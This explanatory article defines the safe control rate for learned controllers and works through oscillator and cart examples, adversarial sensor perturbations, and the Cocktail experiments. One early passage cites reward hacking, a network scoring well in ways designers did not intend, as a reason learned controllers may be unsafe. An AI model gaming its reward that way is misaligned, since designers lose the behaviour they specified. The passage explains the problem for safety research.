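# The safe control rate: measuring how robust a learned controller is to attacks and sensor noise

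## What does it mean for a learned controller to keep a system safe?

The safe control rate measures how dependably an automatic controller keeps a physical system within safe limits. It is the share of possible starting states from which the system, under that controller, never reaches an unsafe state. Researchers use it mainly for learned controllers, such as neural networks. To measure robustness, they often compute it while an attacker or random noise corrupts the controller's sensor readings. The idea belongs to control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems by feedback.

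### The feedback loop

A cruise control, an autopilot and a thermostat all work in a loop. Sensors measure the system, the controller turns the reading into a command, the command changes the system, and a moment later the sensors measure again. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car that follows another car, the gap between them and the car's own speed will do. The *control input* is the command, in this case how hard to accelerate or brake. Write s(t) for the state at time step t and u(t) for the control input. With perfect sensors,

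u(t) = k(s(t)) and s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)),

where k is the controller and f is the system's dynamics, the rule by which one state leads to the next. The two rules combine into one, s(t+1) = f(s(t), k(s(t))), so if nothing else interferes, the starting state settles everything that follows. The resulting sequence of states is a *trajectory*. A *rollout* is one simulated run of the system from one initial state, and it necessarily stops after some finite number of steps.

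Engineers have traditionally derived k from a mathematical model of the system. A neural network controller is instead a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets. In *reinforcement learning*, the program lets the network control the system, usually in simulation, gives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. In *imitation learning*, the network copies the control inputs of a human or an existing controller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the uses of such controllers.

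Neither kind of training guarantees safe behavior. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot controllers, gives two reasons. One is reward hacking, where a network scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The other is overfitting, where a network matches its demonstrations closely but does badly in situations they did not include.

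### An oscillator in a square

The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard test system small enough to work through on paper. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, both use this version of it:

s₁(t+1) = s₁(t) + 0.05 s₂(t)

s₂(t+1) = s₂(t) + 0.05 [(1 − s₁(t)²) s₂(t) − s₁(t) + u(t)] + w(t)

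Here s₁ is a position, s₂ is a velocity, and 0.05 is the time between steps. The control input u must lie between −20 and 20. The last term, w, is a random push between −0.05 and 0.05. Inside the brackets, −s₁ pulls the position back toward zero, as a spring would. The term (1 − s₁²)s₂ speeds up the motion while the position is within 1 of zero and slows it farther out.

The *safe region* X is the set of states the system must never leave. For the oscillator, both numbers in the state must stay between −2 and 2, so X is the square [−2, 2]². The *initial set* X₀ contains the states in which the system may start, and in *Cocktail* it is the same square. A trajectory is safe if every state in it lies in X, and unsafe otherwise.

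Without a controller, the oscillator fails this test from almost every starting state. It settles into a permanent oscillation with a peak velocity of about 2.7.

### Pushes, noise and attacks

Three things can interfere with the control loop. A *disturbance*, such as a gust of wind, a slope in the road, or the term w above, acts on the system itself. *Sensor noise* adds a random error only to the reading. An *attacker* also changes only the reading, but chooses the error at each time step to do the most damage. The *perturbation bound* is the largest error that the noise or the attacker may add at one time step.

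The difference between an error in the reading and a push on the state is easy to lose in the notation. Let d be a small vector. If d is a sensor error, then

u = k(s + d) and the next state is f(s, u).

If d is a push on the true state, then

u = k(s + d) and the next state is f(s + d, u).

The controller computes the same command either way. What differs is the state from which the system moves on.

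*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) studies the sensor version in reinforcement learning. An adversary replaces the state the controller observes with another from an allowed set, while the environment continues from the true state. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), distinguishes this from an older meaning of "robust", which concerns worst-case changes in the dynamics. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker knows the controller and its defenses and sees the true state in real time.

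Sensor errors can occur without an attack. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) give the examples of a tunnel blocking a GPS signal and a vision network misestimating the state from camera images. They include a disturbance w and a sensor error d in one formula, written here as f(s, k(s + d), w), and assume the worst case for both. An additive error can represent any mistake in the state estimate if its bound is large enough, but a larger bound makes the analysis more pessimistic.

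*Cocktail* is less consistent about where the perturbation enters. Its general equation lists the perturbation as an argument of f, which suggests a disturbance to the system itself, but its training procedure computes k(s + d), which treats the perturbation as an error in the controller's reading of the state.

One step of the oscillator shows how much the distinction matters. In place of a neural network, take a simple hand-written rule, u = −10s₁ − 8s₂, which pulls the position toward zero and brakes the velocity. Put the oscillator at (−1.5, 1.9), close to the upper edge of the square, and set w to zero. With a correct reading, u = 15 − 15.2 = −0.2. The position moves to −1.5 + 0.05 × 1.9 = −1.405. The velocity becomes

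1.9 + 0.05 × [(1 − 2.25) × 1.9 + 1.5 − 0.2] = 1.9 − 0.054 = 1.846.

The oscillator is slowing down, and if nothing interferes it goes on to settle at the origin.

Now let an attacker lower both readings by 0.2, a tenth of the largest safe value. The controller receives (−1.7, 1.7) and computes u = 17 − 13.6 = 3.4. The true state is still (−1.5, 1.9), so the velocity becomes

1.9 + 0.05 × [(1 − 2.25) × 1.9 + 1.5 + 3.4] = 1.9 + 0.126 = 2.026,

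which is outside the safe region after a single step. If the same d had moved the true state instead, the oscillator would have been at (−1.7, 1.7), the command would again have been 3.4, and the next state would have been safe.

| Case | True state | Reading | Control input | Next state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | (−1.5, 1.9) | (−1.5, 1.9) | −0.2 | (−1.405, 1.846) | yes |
| Sensor error d | (−1.5, 1.9) | (−1.7, 1.7) | 3.4 | (−1.405, 2.026) | no |
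| Push d on the state | (−1.7, 1.7) | (−1.7, 1.7) | 3.4 | (−1.615, 1.794) | yes |

The same step shows how noise differs from an attack. Suppose the two errors are random, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The velocity passes 2 only if 10d₁ + 8d₂ is below −3.075, which happens in about 1.1% of draws. An attacker with the same bound can pick such a pair every time. A long run includes many draws, but random errors have no tendency to keep pushing the system in the same direction from one step to the next.

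### Reachable sets and invariant sets

A rollout follows one start and one sequence of errors. To cover all cases at once, control theorists use the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can be in at or by a given time, over all allowed starts and perturbations. For the single start (−1.5, 1.9), with sensor errors up to 0.2 in each coordinate and w free within its limits, the reachable set after one step is a line segment with position −1.405 and velocities from 1.616 to 2.076. Part of that segment lies outside the square, so this start is not safe in the worst case.

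When k is a neural network and there are many steps to cover, computing the reachable set exactly is generally infeasible. Analysts instead compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set, often a box, that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to enclose all possible next states in a box, treat that box as the new set of starting states, and repeat.

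If every box stays inside the safe region, every trajectory does too, for as many steps as the calculation covers. If a box extends outside the region, the calculation does not establish whether any trajectory leaves it. With correct readings, the velocity in the example lands between 1.796 and 1.896, which is safe. A crude calculation might return the range 1.7 to 2.05, which is a valid over-approximation but raises a false alarm because it includes unsafe velocities that the system cannot reach. The calculation can also run backward from the unsafe states to collect every state that could lead to them. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, a start outside that collection is safe.

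Reachable sets of this kind cover a finite stretch of time. An *invariant set* has no time limit, because a system that starts inside it never leaves under any allowed perturbation. If the set lies within the safe region, every start in it is safe forever. Wang and colleagues (2020) ask whether the oscillator stays in its square if it starts at (1, 1). They compute an invariant set for each of two neural controllers and find that both sets contain (1, 1), so the oscillator stays in the square under either controller. Their analysis allows for every disturbance w within its limits, but it doesn't cover errors in the controller's reading of the state.

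### Why a high reward does not settle the question

The usual score in reinforcement learning is the expected total reward, an average over starts and over chance. The 2020 paper also supplies a typical reward for the oscillator. At each step the controller earns

10 − λ₁(|s₁| + |s₂|) − λ₂(|u| + |u − u′|),

where u′ is the previous control input and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designer picks. The 10 rewards a safe step, and the rest penalizes distance from the origin and large or jerky commands.

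Suppose controller A is safe from every start but uses a lot of control effort, and earns a reward of 6 per step, or 1,200 over 200 steps. Controller B earns 9 per step from 95% of the starts but leaves the safe region at once from the other 5%, with a penalty of 100 each time. B's average is 0.95 × 1,800 − 0.05 × 100 = 1,705, so B scores much better. The penalty would have to exceed 10,200 to reverse this ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of penalty, and the average score still does not show how many starts fail.

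The effect was milder with the two real controllers. Wang and colleagues trained both on the reward above, with different weights, and ran each for 200 steps from 500 starts. They drew the starts from the union of the two invariant sets, so at least one controller was provably safe from each start. The controller that used less control effort stayed safe from 86.4% of the starts, and the other from 95.6%.

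One response, common in research on safe reinforcement learning, is to limit the average amount of violation and maximize reward subject to that limit. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, point out that the limit applies to the total over starts and trajectories, so even an optimal solution can include individual trajectories that break the safety condition. The mismatch comes from adding up violations. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) notes that reachability objectives, unlike rewards, do not add up over time. For the same reason, *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which monitors robots trained by imitation, replaces the usual sum with a minimum, so that one violation makes the whole run count as unsafe, however good the rest was.

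Li and colleagues score each starting state by the worst moment of its trajectory. For the oscillator, let h(s) be the larger of |s₁| and |s₂|, minus 2, so that h is positive exactly when the state is outside the square. The score is the maximum of h over the whole trajectory, and the starting state is safe if its score is zero or less. The attacked step above gives h = 0.026, which would barely change a sum over a hundred steps but is enough to make the maximum positive, so the starting state counts as unsafe.

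All the starts that pass form the set of states from which this particular controller keeps the system safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the same kind of set with an adversarial disturbance acting on the dynamics, and distinguishes it from the larger set of states from which some controller could keep the system safe. Even the larger set may not cover the whole safe region. For example, from the corner (2, 2), the oscillator's position moves to 2.1 in one step, outside the safe region, whatever the control input.

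## How is the safe control rate defined, and where does the idea come from?

The safe control rate turns this set of safe starts into a single number. In *Cocktail*, Wang and colleagues define the *safe initial set* of a controller as

X′ = { s₀ in X₀ : if s(0) = s₀, then s(t) is in X for every t ≥ 0 }

and the *safe control rate* as its size relative to the initial set,

|X′| / |X₀|.

The bars stand for length, area or volume, depending on how many numbers make up the state. The oscillator's initial set is a square of area 16, so a rate of 95% means the safe starting states cover an area of 15.2.

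Even a perfect controller can fall short of 100%, because some starts, such as the corner (2, 2), fail whatever the control input. A start fails after one step if its next position, s₁ + 0.05s₂, is above 2 or below −2. These starts fill two thin triangles at opposite corners of the square, with a combined area of 0.2, so no controller can have a true rate above 98.75%.

Wang and colleagues define a controller's robustness as its safe control rate "under optimized adversarial attacks or random measurement noises". The same ratio measures the controller's safety when there is no perturbation.

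### Two quantities under one name

The "or" in that definition joins two different quantities. If nothing interferes with the system, each start has exactly one trajectory, which is either safe or unsafe. Once errors enter at every step, each start has many possible trajectories, and the formula for X′ doesn't specify which of them must be safe. (The same paper's definition of an invariant set does specify this. It requires safety for every disturbance w within its limits.)

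One way to fill the gap is to require safety against everything the attacker could do. This gives the *worst-case rate*. Over T steps, it is

|{ s₀ in X₀ : s(t) is in X for t = 0, …, T, for every allowed sequence d(0), …, d(T−1) }| / |X₀|.

The other way is to draw the errors at random and average. Let p(s₀) be the probability that a trajectory from s₀ stays in X for all T steps. The *noisy rate* is the average of p over the initial set:

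(1 / |X₀|) ∫ p(s₀) ds₀, with the integral taken over X₀.

If there is also a disturbance w, the worst-case rate requires safety for every allowed value of w, and the noisy rate averages over w as well as the errors. A starting state that stays safe under 99% of the random error sequences counts as 0.99 in the noisy rate's average and as 0 in the worst-case rate. If the noise stays within the attacker's bound, the noisy rate is at least as high as the worst-case rate.

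A system with four safe states is enough to show how much they can differ. A cart stands on a track at position 1, 2, 3 or 4, and falls off if it reaches 0 or 5. At each step the controller reads the position and moves the cart one place right if the reading is 2 or less, or one place left if it is 3 or more. With correct readings, the cart ends up alternating between 2 and 3 forever, so the safe control rate is 100%. The second case adds an error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to the reading.

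Over one step, the cart can fall only from the two outer positions. A cart at 1 falls if the error is +2, because the controller then reads 3 and moves it left. An attacker can always choose that error, but random noise produces it only a fifth of the time if all five values are equally likely. The same is true of a cart at 4 and an error of −2. The worst-case rate is therefore 2/4, or 50%, and the noisy rate is (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4, or 90%.

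Over two steps, an attacker can also make a cart that starts at 2 fall, by sending it to 1 and then off the edge. Random noise does this only if an error of +1 or +2 is followed by an error of +2, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A cart that starts at 1 and survives the first step is at 2, too far from the edge to fall on the second step, so its probability of staying on is still 0.8. The noisy rate is now (0.8 + 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.8)/4 = 86%, while the worst-case rate has dropped to zero.

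| Steps | Worst-case rate | Noisy rate | Rate if the attacker always adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 86% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 28% | 0% |

The last column is an *attacked rate*, the safe control rate under one particular attack method. Always adding 2 pushes the cart left, which is a poor choice if the cart starts at 4, so over one or two steps this attack fails from some starts where a better one would succeed. An attacked rate is never lower than the worst-case rate.

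### What has to be fixed before the number means anything

The table weights all four positions equally. If the cart instead starts at 2 or 3 with probability 0.4 each, and at 1 or 4 with probability 0.1 each, the one-step worst-case rate rises from 50% to 80% and the noisy rate from 90% to 96%, with no change to the controller. A ratio of areas or volumes also weights all parts of the initial set equally, though a real system may start in some parts more often than in others.

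The experimenter chooses the initial set. For the oscillator, Wang and colleagues use the whole safe region. For the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, they use a small box around the balanced state, with every coordinate between −0.2 and 0.2. They could not use the whole safe region because it limits only the cart's position and the pole's angle. It leaves both velocities unlimited, so its volume is infinite and a fraction of it would be meaningless.

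The rate also depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system has to stay safe. The definition of X′ sets no time limit, but a simulation has to stop. In *Cocktail* the horizon is 100 steps for the oscillator and 200 for the cartpole, or 5 and 4 seconds of simulated time. A longer horizon can only lower the rate, because it gives every trajectory more chances to fail and a failed trajectory still counts as failed even if it recovers. On the track, the noisy rate loses about 6% of its value with each further step and tends to zero. The same happens in any system where noise always has a fixed chance, however small, of causing a failure within some number of steps. For such a system, the rate is zero under the literal definition, with no limit on t, so it is informative only with a stated horizon.

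The perturbation bound can matter just as much. If the cart's position reading is never wrong by more than 1, the controller always moves the cart inward from positions 1 and 4, and both rates are 100% over any horizon. With a bound of 2, the worst-case rate falls to zero in two steps. Wang and colleagues give the size of their attacks and noise only as a range, 10% to 15% of the bound on the state values.

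Finally, the equations and the training procedure in *Cocktail* are inconsistent about whether the perturbation alters the state itself or the sensor reading of it. *Cocktail* describes the noise in its experiments as added "to the system state", which could mean either. The term "measurement noise" suggests sensor error, so the perturbation was more plausibly meant to alter the reading.

On the track, the harmful attacks in the two versions have opposite signs. When the cart is at 1, adding 2 to its reading sends it over the edge. Pushing the cart itself by 2 puts it at 3, and the controller then moves it to 2, so the harmful push is −2. Reproducing a published rate therefore requires knowing which version the simulation used.

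### Where the term came from

Wang and two colleagues used the term "safe control rate" in 2020, before it had a definition. They used it as a row label in their tables of results, without a formula, and called the same figures the "average system safety rate" in the text. All three also co-wrote *Cocktail*, with three other researchers.

The 2020 paper includes a disturbance w but no attacker or sensor noise. It poses the safety problem for every possible disturbance but measures the rate under random ones, so its figures are like rates measured under sensor noise, except that the randomness affects the system instead of the sensor readings. The paper also reports the rate for disturbances two and four times as large as the design allowed for, in effect already using it as a measure of robustness.

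The two papers also used different initial sets. The 2020 paper took its initial states from the union of the controllers' invariant sets, while the 2021 paper took them from the whole square. Their safe control rates for the same oscillator are therefore not comparable.

### Basin stability and survivability

Researchers in nonlinear dynamics had introduced nearly the same ratio several years earlier, for systems with no controller. Many natural and technical systems can settle into more than one long-term state. The Amazon, for example, may persist either as rainforest or as savanna. The usual test, linear stability analysis, examines how such a system responds to a very small disturbance, so a system can pass it easily even if a larger shock would push it into another state.

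Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring the *basin of attraction*, the set of all starts from which the system returns to the desired state. Write B for the basin and Q for a set of possible starts with finite volume. *Basin stability* is

|B ∩ Q| / |Q|,

the probability that the system returns after a shock that puts it at a random point of Q.

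Their forest model shows what this adds. In the model, C is the share of land under forest. Above a critical cover, C changes at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC, where r governs growth and x is the death rate. Below the critical cover, trees only die, because there is too little forest to sustain the rainfall. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at a cover of 0.8 and recovers from small disturbances at a speed that depends only on r − x. If a drier climate raises the critical cover from 0.2 to 0.6, this recovery speed stays the same. But the chance that the forest recovers from a shock that leaves it at a random cover between 0 and 1 falls from 80% to 40%.

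The shape of a basin is very hard to find when the state has many coordinates, but its relative volume is much easier to estimate by simulating from random starting states and counting how many return. Menck and colleagues did this for networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, whose state has 300 coordinates. They also tried other choices of Q and found no qualitative difference in the results, though this may not hold for other systems.

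Basin stability depends only on where a trajectory ends, so it misses fatal damage that occurs on the way. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a penguin that skis down a mountain, tumbles over a cliff and slides on to the finish. A more serious example in the paper is a model of the Earth's carbon cycle, in which some trajectories pass through a state with almost no carbon on land before they recover. These trajectories count as successes under basin stability, although, as Hellmann and colleagues remark, civilization would have collapsed in the meantime.

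Their alternative, *survivability*, is the share of starting states from which the system stays within a desirable region up to time t. In practice, it often differs from basin stability. When they disturbed each of the 236 nodes in a model of the Scandinavian power grid in turn, they found no significant correlation between the two measures. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, by van Kan and colleagues, addresses the same weakness by generalizing basin stability to account for how the system behaves before it settles.

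Hellmann and colleagues mostly draw their starts from the desirable region itself. Nitzbon, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability*, keep the two sets apart. They write X⁰ for the set of starts, X⁺ for the desirable region and Xˢ for the starts from which the system never leaves X⁺, and define survivability as

|Xˢ| / |X⁰|.

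If X⁰ is the initial set and X⁺ is the safe region, this is the safe control rate without perturbations. Nothing else needs to change, because a system with a fixed controller is itself a dynamical system. *Cocktail* cites neither basin stability nor survivability, and may well have arrived at the ratio independently.

The two measures differ in what happens after the start. In survivability, the random shock sets the starting state and the system then runs undisturbed, so the curve of survivability against time can level off early. In the power grid, it leveled off within about a second because the first swing after the shock largely decided the outcome. With new noise at every step, the curve may not level off above zero, as the cart on the track shows.

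Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, extended basin stability to noisy systems by the same step that leads to the noisy rate. They assign each start a probability instead of a 1 or 0, then average over the starts. Their probability is that of being in a target set at a randomly chosen time, so leaving the set temporarily doesn't count as failure. They also point out that one doesn't need to estimate this probability separately for each start. Running the noisy system once from a randomly drawn start gives a yes-or-no result whose expected value is the average probability over the starts, so a noisy system needs no more runs than a deterministic one. The same argument holds for the noisy rate.

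Sampling rollouts can't establish the worst-case rate, because a safe rollout shows only that one sequence of errors did no harm, and the best possible attack may be unknown. Hellmann and colleagues discuss a similar obstacle with the *viability kernel*, the set of starting states from which some control strategy could keep the system in its desirable region. As far as they know, sampling can't measure this set, because whether a state belongs to it depends on the best possible control, which may be unknown.

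Researchers still use both older measures for power grids and adapt them to their purposes. For example, Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022), in *Ambient Forcing*, count a grid as surviving a voltage disturbance unless the voltage at some node stays more than 10% off for over 5 seconds. Under the safe control rate, a single bad step is a failure.

### The same quantity under other names

Searches find the term "safe control rate" only in the 2020 and 2021 papers, although they could miss a paper that uses it only in the body text, and the same group may have used it again. Other work on learned controllers measures much the same thing without using the term.

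*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) reports an "unsafe ratio", the fraction of 10-second trajectories that leave the safe set while the controller works from a faulty estimate of the state. One minus this ratio is a safe control rate with a 10-second horizon. In two of the paper's three test systems, the error is a fixed function of the true state. For example, a simulated vehicle's perceived heading is its true heading plus the sine of the sum of its two position coordinates. Each starting state in these two systems therefore has only one trajectory, so there is no need to choose between the worst case and the average.

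Sun and colleagues are also unusually explicit about the initial set. They warn that starts far from the boundary make the ratio look good, so they use starts from which the system would leave the safe set within one second if the control input were zero. From these starts, controllers that treated the perceived state as correct failed 58%, 85% and 61% of the time in the three systems. Those figures are little help in estimating how often the same controllers would fail from ordinary starts.

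Some researchers bound the safe or unsafe share of starting states instead of estimating it. *Failing with Grace* (2021) computes an upper bound on the volume of starting states from which a robot might escape its safe set, and retrains the controller to shrink that bound. Retraining reduced the bound by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for three neural controllers. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines formal checks of 2,000 random starting states into a statistical lower bound on the safe share of the whole initial set, with a separate bound for each horizon.

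A similar name can also refer to a different quantity. The "absolute safety rate" in *SABLAS* (2022) is the proportion of time that a system spends outside a dangerous set. A drone that clips a building for one second of a 100-second flight scores 99% on that measure, but its start counts as unsafe in the safe control rate. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) studies attacks on the observed state, the same threat as in *Cocktail*, but reports average reward and average cost, where cost measures safety violations. In one of its tests, an attack raised the average cost from about 1 to more than 90. The average doesn't show whether the increase came from a few disastrous starts or from nearly all of them.

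## What did the first experiments find, and how much came from the test set-up?

The 2021 experiments in *Cocktail* used the safe control rate to judge a new way of building controllers. Engineers often have several imperfect controllers for one system, each better than the others in some states. Wang and colleagues wanted to combine these "experts" into one neural network that would keep the system safe across more starting states, use less control effort and be easier to verify formally.

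### Mixing two experts and copying the mixture

Each of the three test systems had two experts. For the oscillator and the cartpole, both experts were neural networks trained by the same reinforcement learning method with different settings. For the third system, one expert was a network of this kind and the other was a polynomial formula from earlier control theory research.

An additional network learns to combine the experts. At each time step it takes in the state and outputs a weight for each expert, and the control input is

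u = clip(a₁k₁(s) + a₂k₂(s)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the experts, a₁ and a₂ are the weights, and "clip" cuts the result off at the largest input the system allows. Reinforcement learning trains this network with a large penalty for leaving the safe region and, inside the region, a reward that shrinks as the control input grows. The weights may be negative or larger than 1, and they don't have to add up to 1. Suppose both experts command −3 in a state where the system needs −12. A scheme that switches between the experts can deliver only −3, but weights of 2 and 2 deliver −12.

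Since the weights (1, 0) reproduce the first expert exactly, the best possible mixture is at least as good as either expert. Wang and colleagues argue that training will find this best mixture, based on a convergence theorem for one reinforcement learning method. But the theorem is about total expected reward, and a controller with the highest reward may not have the highest safe control rate.

The mixture is awkward to use because it consists of both experts plus the network that weights them. A second stage, *distillation*, therefore trains a single "student" network to reproduce the mixture's commands. In plain distillation, the training program minimizes the squared difference ℓ between the student's command and the mixture's. Robust distillation adds two things. With a fixed probability, the program first shifts the state that the student receives by

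d = Δ · sign(∇ₛ ℓ),

where Δ is the perturbation bound. The gradient ∇ₛ ℓ gives the direction in which the student's error grows fastest, and the sign function pushes each coordinate to its limit in that direction. The student still has to output the right command for the unshifted state. The program also penalizes large weights inside the student network.

Both additions make the student's command less sensitive to small changes in the reading. One measure of this sensitivity is the *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Robust distillation lowered it from 20.5 to 7.6 for the oscillator, from 12.1 to 7.1 for the third system and from 126.1 to 72.5 for the cartpole. The plain student had neither addition, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shifted states from that of the penalty on large weights.

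### The published rates

For each system, Wang and colleagues simulated the controllers from 500 random starting points in the initial set. They tested the two students without perturbations, under attack and with random noise. The attack used the same gradient formula as the training, with a bound at least as large, and the noise was uniformly distributed.

| System | Student network | No perturbation | Under attack | With noise |
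|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | plain | 98.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Oscillator | robust | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Third system | plain | 97.6% | 91.6% | 96% |
| Third system | robust | 99% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Cartpole | plain | 99% | 92.2% | 96.4% |
| Cartpole | robust | 98.6% | 96% | 98.4% |

The percentages are easier to judge as counts of failed starts, each worth 0.2 percentage points. Under attack, the plain student failed from 24 starts on the oscillator, 42 on the third system and 39 on the cartpole, compared with 6, 9 and 20 for the robust student. Without perturbations, the two students' failure counts differed by at most seven on every system.

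Most of the improvement over the experts came from the earlier mixing step. Without any perturbation, the two oscillator experts failed from 75 and 103 starts, and the mixture failed from 10. On the cartpole, the experts failed from 92 and 80 starts, and the mixture from 5. A method from the group's 2020 paper, which switches between the experts, failed from 58 starts on the oscillator and 48 on the cartpole.

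These gaps are too large to be luck, but their cause is less clear. Training the mixture adds a round of reinforcement learning, with a reward that directly penalizes leaving the safe region. The published comparison doesn't include a network trained from scratch on that reward for the same length of time, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from the experts.

### What the control effort shows

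Wang and colleagues also report the sum of |u| over all the steps of a run, averaged over runs, which they call the control energy. The two students look far less alike on this measure.

| System | Student network | No perturbation | Under attack | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | plain | 94.6 | 837.3 | 383.8 |
| Oscillator | robust | 86.2 | 132.1 | 98.9 |
| Third system | plain | 12.3 | 149.2 | 61.3 |
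| Third system | robust | 11.8 | 25.7 | 15.5 |
| Cartpole | plain | 29 | 30.6 | 31.1 |
| Cartpole | robust | 27.7 | 29.1 | 28.1 |

The plain student on the oscillator is the clearest case. Noise left its safe control rate unchanged at 98.4% but quadrupled its control energy. Under attack, the energy rose almost ninefold, to an average of 8.4 per step when the largest possible input is 20, while the rate fell by only 3.2 points. The oscillator stayed in its square because the controller kept making large corrections, many of them presumably to errors that existed only in the readings. In a real machine, commands like these would waste power and wear out the motor.

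The cartpole shows the reverse. The attack raised the plain student's energy by about 5% but cut its safe control rate from 99% to 92.2%, so neither measure can replace the other.

The energy average also covers only the safe starts, so a run that swings wildly and then leaves the safe region lowers the safe control rate but isn't counted in the energy average. Two controllers with different safe initial sets therefore have their energy averaged over different starts, and the weaker controller's average may exclude the most demanding ones. On the oscillator, the second expert's energy figure of 97.9 excludes the one-fifth of starts from which it failed.

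A yes-or-no measure also doesn't show where a safe system ends up. Wang and colleagues plot four trajectories of the oscillator under the robust student, and all four settle near position 0.5 with zero velocity, well away from the origin. The spring-like term in the oscillator's equation pulls it back toward the origin, so the controller must apply an input of 0.5 at every step to hold it still. Over 100 steps that comes to 50, more than half of the reported energy of 86.2. Whether this matters depends on the task. A thermostat that held a room at the wrong temperature would also have a perfect safe control rate if that temperature were within the limits.

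### Starts that no controller could save

The robust student scored 98.8% on the oscillator in all three conditions, with six failures each time. Those failures were due more to the square than to the network.

As shown earlier, the oscillator leaves the square in one step from two thin triangles with a combined area of 0.2, whatever the control input. A few more starts survive the first step and fail on the second. Take position 1.88 and velocity 2. The position moves to 1.88 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.98, which is still safe. Meanwhile the controller brakes as hard as it can, with u = −20, and without any disturbance the velocity becomes

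2 + 0.05 × [(1 − 1.88²) × 2 − 1.88 − 20] = 0.65.

The next position is 1.98 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 2.0125, outside the square. Even the most helpful disturbance, −0.05, would reduce this only to 2.01.

Such starts form a narrow strip along the inner edge of each triangle. At a given starting velocity, the strip's width is 0.05 times the velocity that remains after one step of full braking. The strip is widest, at about 0.03, for a starting velocity of 2, and it disappears below about 1.3, where one step of braking is enough to reverse the motion. The two strips together have an area of about 0.02. There are no further strips, because a second step of full braking reverses the motion even from the fastest of these starts.

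The doomed starts cover an area of about 0.22 out of the square's 16, or 1.4%, so no controller can have a true safe control rate above about 98.6%. A random sample of 500 contains seven doomed starts on average, and five or nine would not be unusual. Without perturbations, the mixture failed from ten starts, the plain student from eight and the robust student from six. All three rates are about as high as any controller can achieve, so their order is not meaningful.

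The raw figures understate how well robust distillation did under attack. A controller will fail from a doomed start whether or not its readings are correct. If Wang and colleagues used the same 500 starts in each condition, as their description suggests, the robust student's six failures probably came from the same six doomed starts each time, and the attack caused no additional failures. The plain student's 24 failures would then include about 18 that a better controller could have avoided.

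The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the noise altered the controller's reading or moved the oscillator itself, but the same reasoning helps here. If the noise moved the oscillator by a random amount of up to 0.2 in each coordinate, many starts near the left and right edges would be pushed out before the controller could respond. On average, 2.7% of all starts, or 13 to 14 in 500, would leave on the first step. With noise of up to 0.3, the average would be 19 in 500. The two students failed from only eight and six starts over the whole run, which fits errors in the reading much better.

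The cartpole has no ceiling of this kind if its motor is strong enough. It starts at angles of up to 0.2 radians, and the limit is 0.209, about half a degree higher. Even from the worst start, with the pole falling at 0.2 radians per second, the first step brings the angle only to 0.204. Wang and colleagues don't state a limit on the force, but with a force of 10 the pole would turn back at about 0.206. The robust student's seven failures without perturbations, and the 13 more that the attack added, are therefore probably real failures of control. On this evidence the cartpole is the better test, although its rates look much like the oscillator's.

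### A published rate above the ceiling

The third system has three coordinates and follows the equations

x′ = y + 0.5z², y′ = z, z′ = u,

where the prime stands for the rate of change. Wang and colleagues give the same box as both safe region and initial set, with each coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5. They allow control inputs between −10 and 10 and simulate in time steps of 0.05.

The system is like a car approaching a wall, where x is the position, y is roughly the speed, and a negative z acts as the brake. The control input can change z almost at once, but the safe region limits how hard the car can brake, because z must never go below −0.5. A car that starts too close to the wall for its speed will hit it.

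If the system starts at x = 0.4 and y = 0.4, for example, y needs at least 0.8 units of time to reach zero, because it can fall by at most 0.5 per unit. During that time y averages at least 0.2, so x would have to rise by at least 0.16, to at least 0.56. The limit on x is 0.5, so the system leaves the box before y reaches zero.

In general, if y starts at a positive value y₀, then x rises by at least y₀², the stopping distance. The start is doomed if its distance from the limit, 0.5 − x₀, is less than that. The box has a volume of 1, so the doomed share is

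∫ y² dy from 0 to 0.5 = 1/24, or about 4.2%.

The simulation's time steps raise this to about 4.5%, because y keeps its old value for a whole step before each drop.

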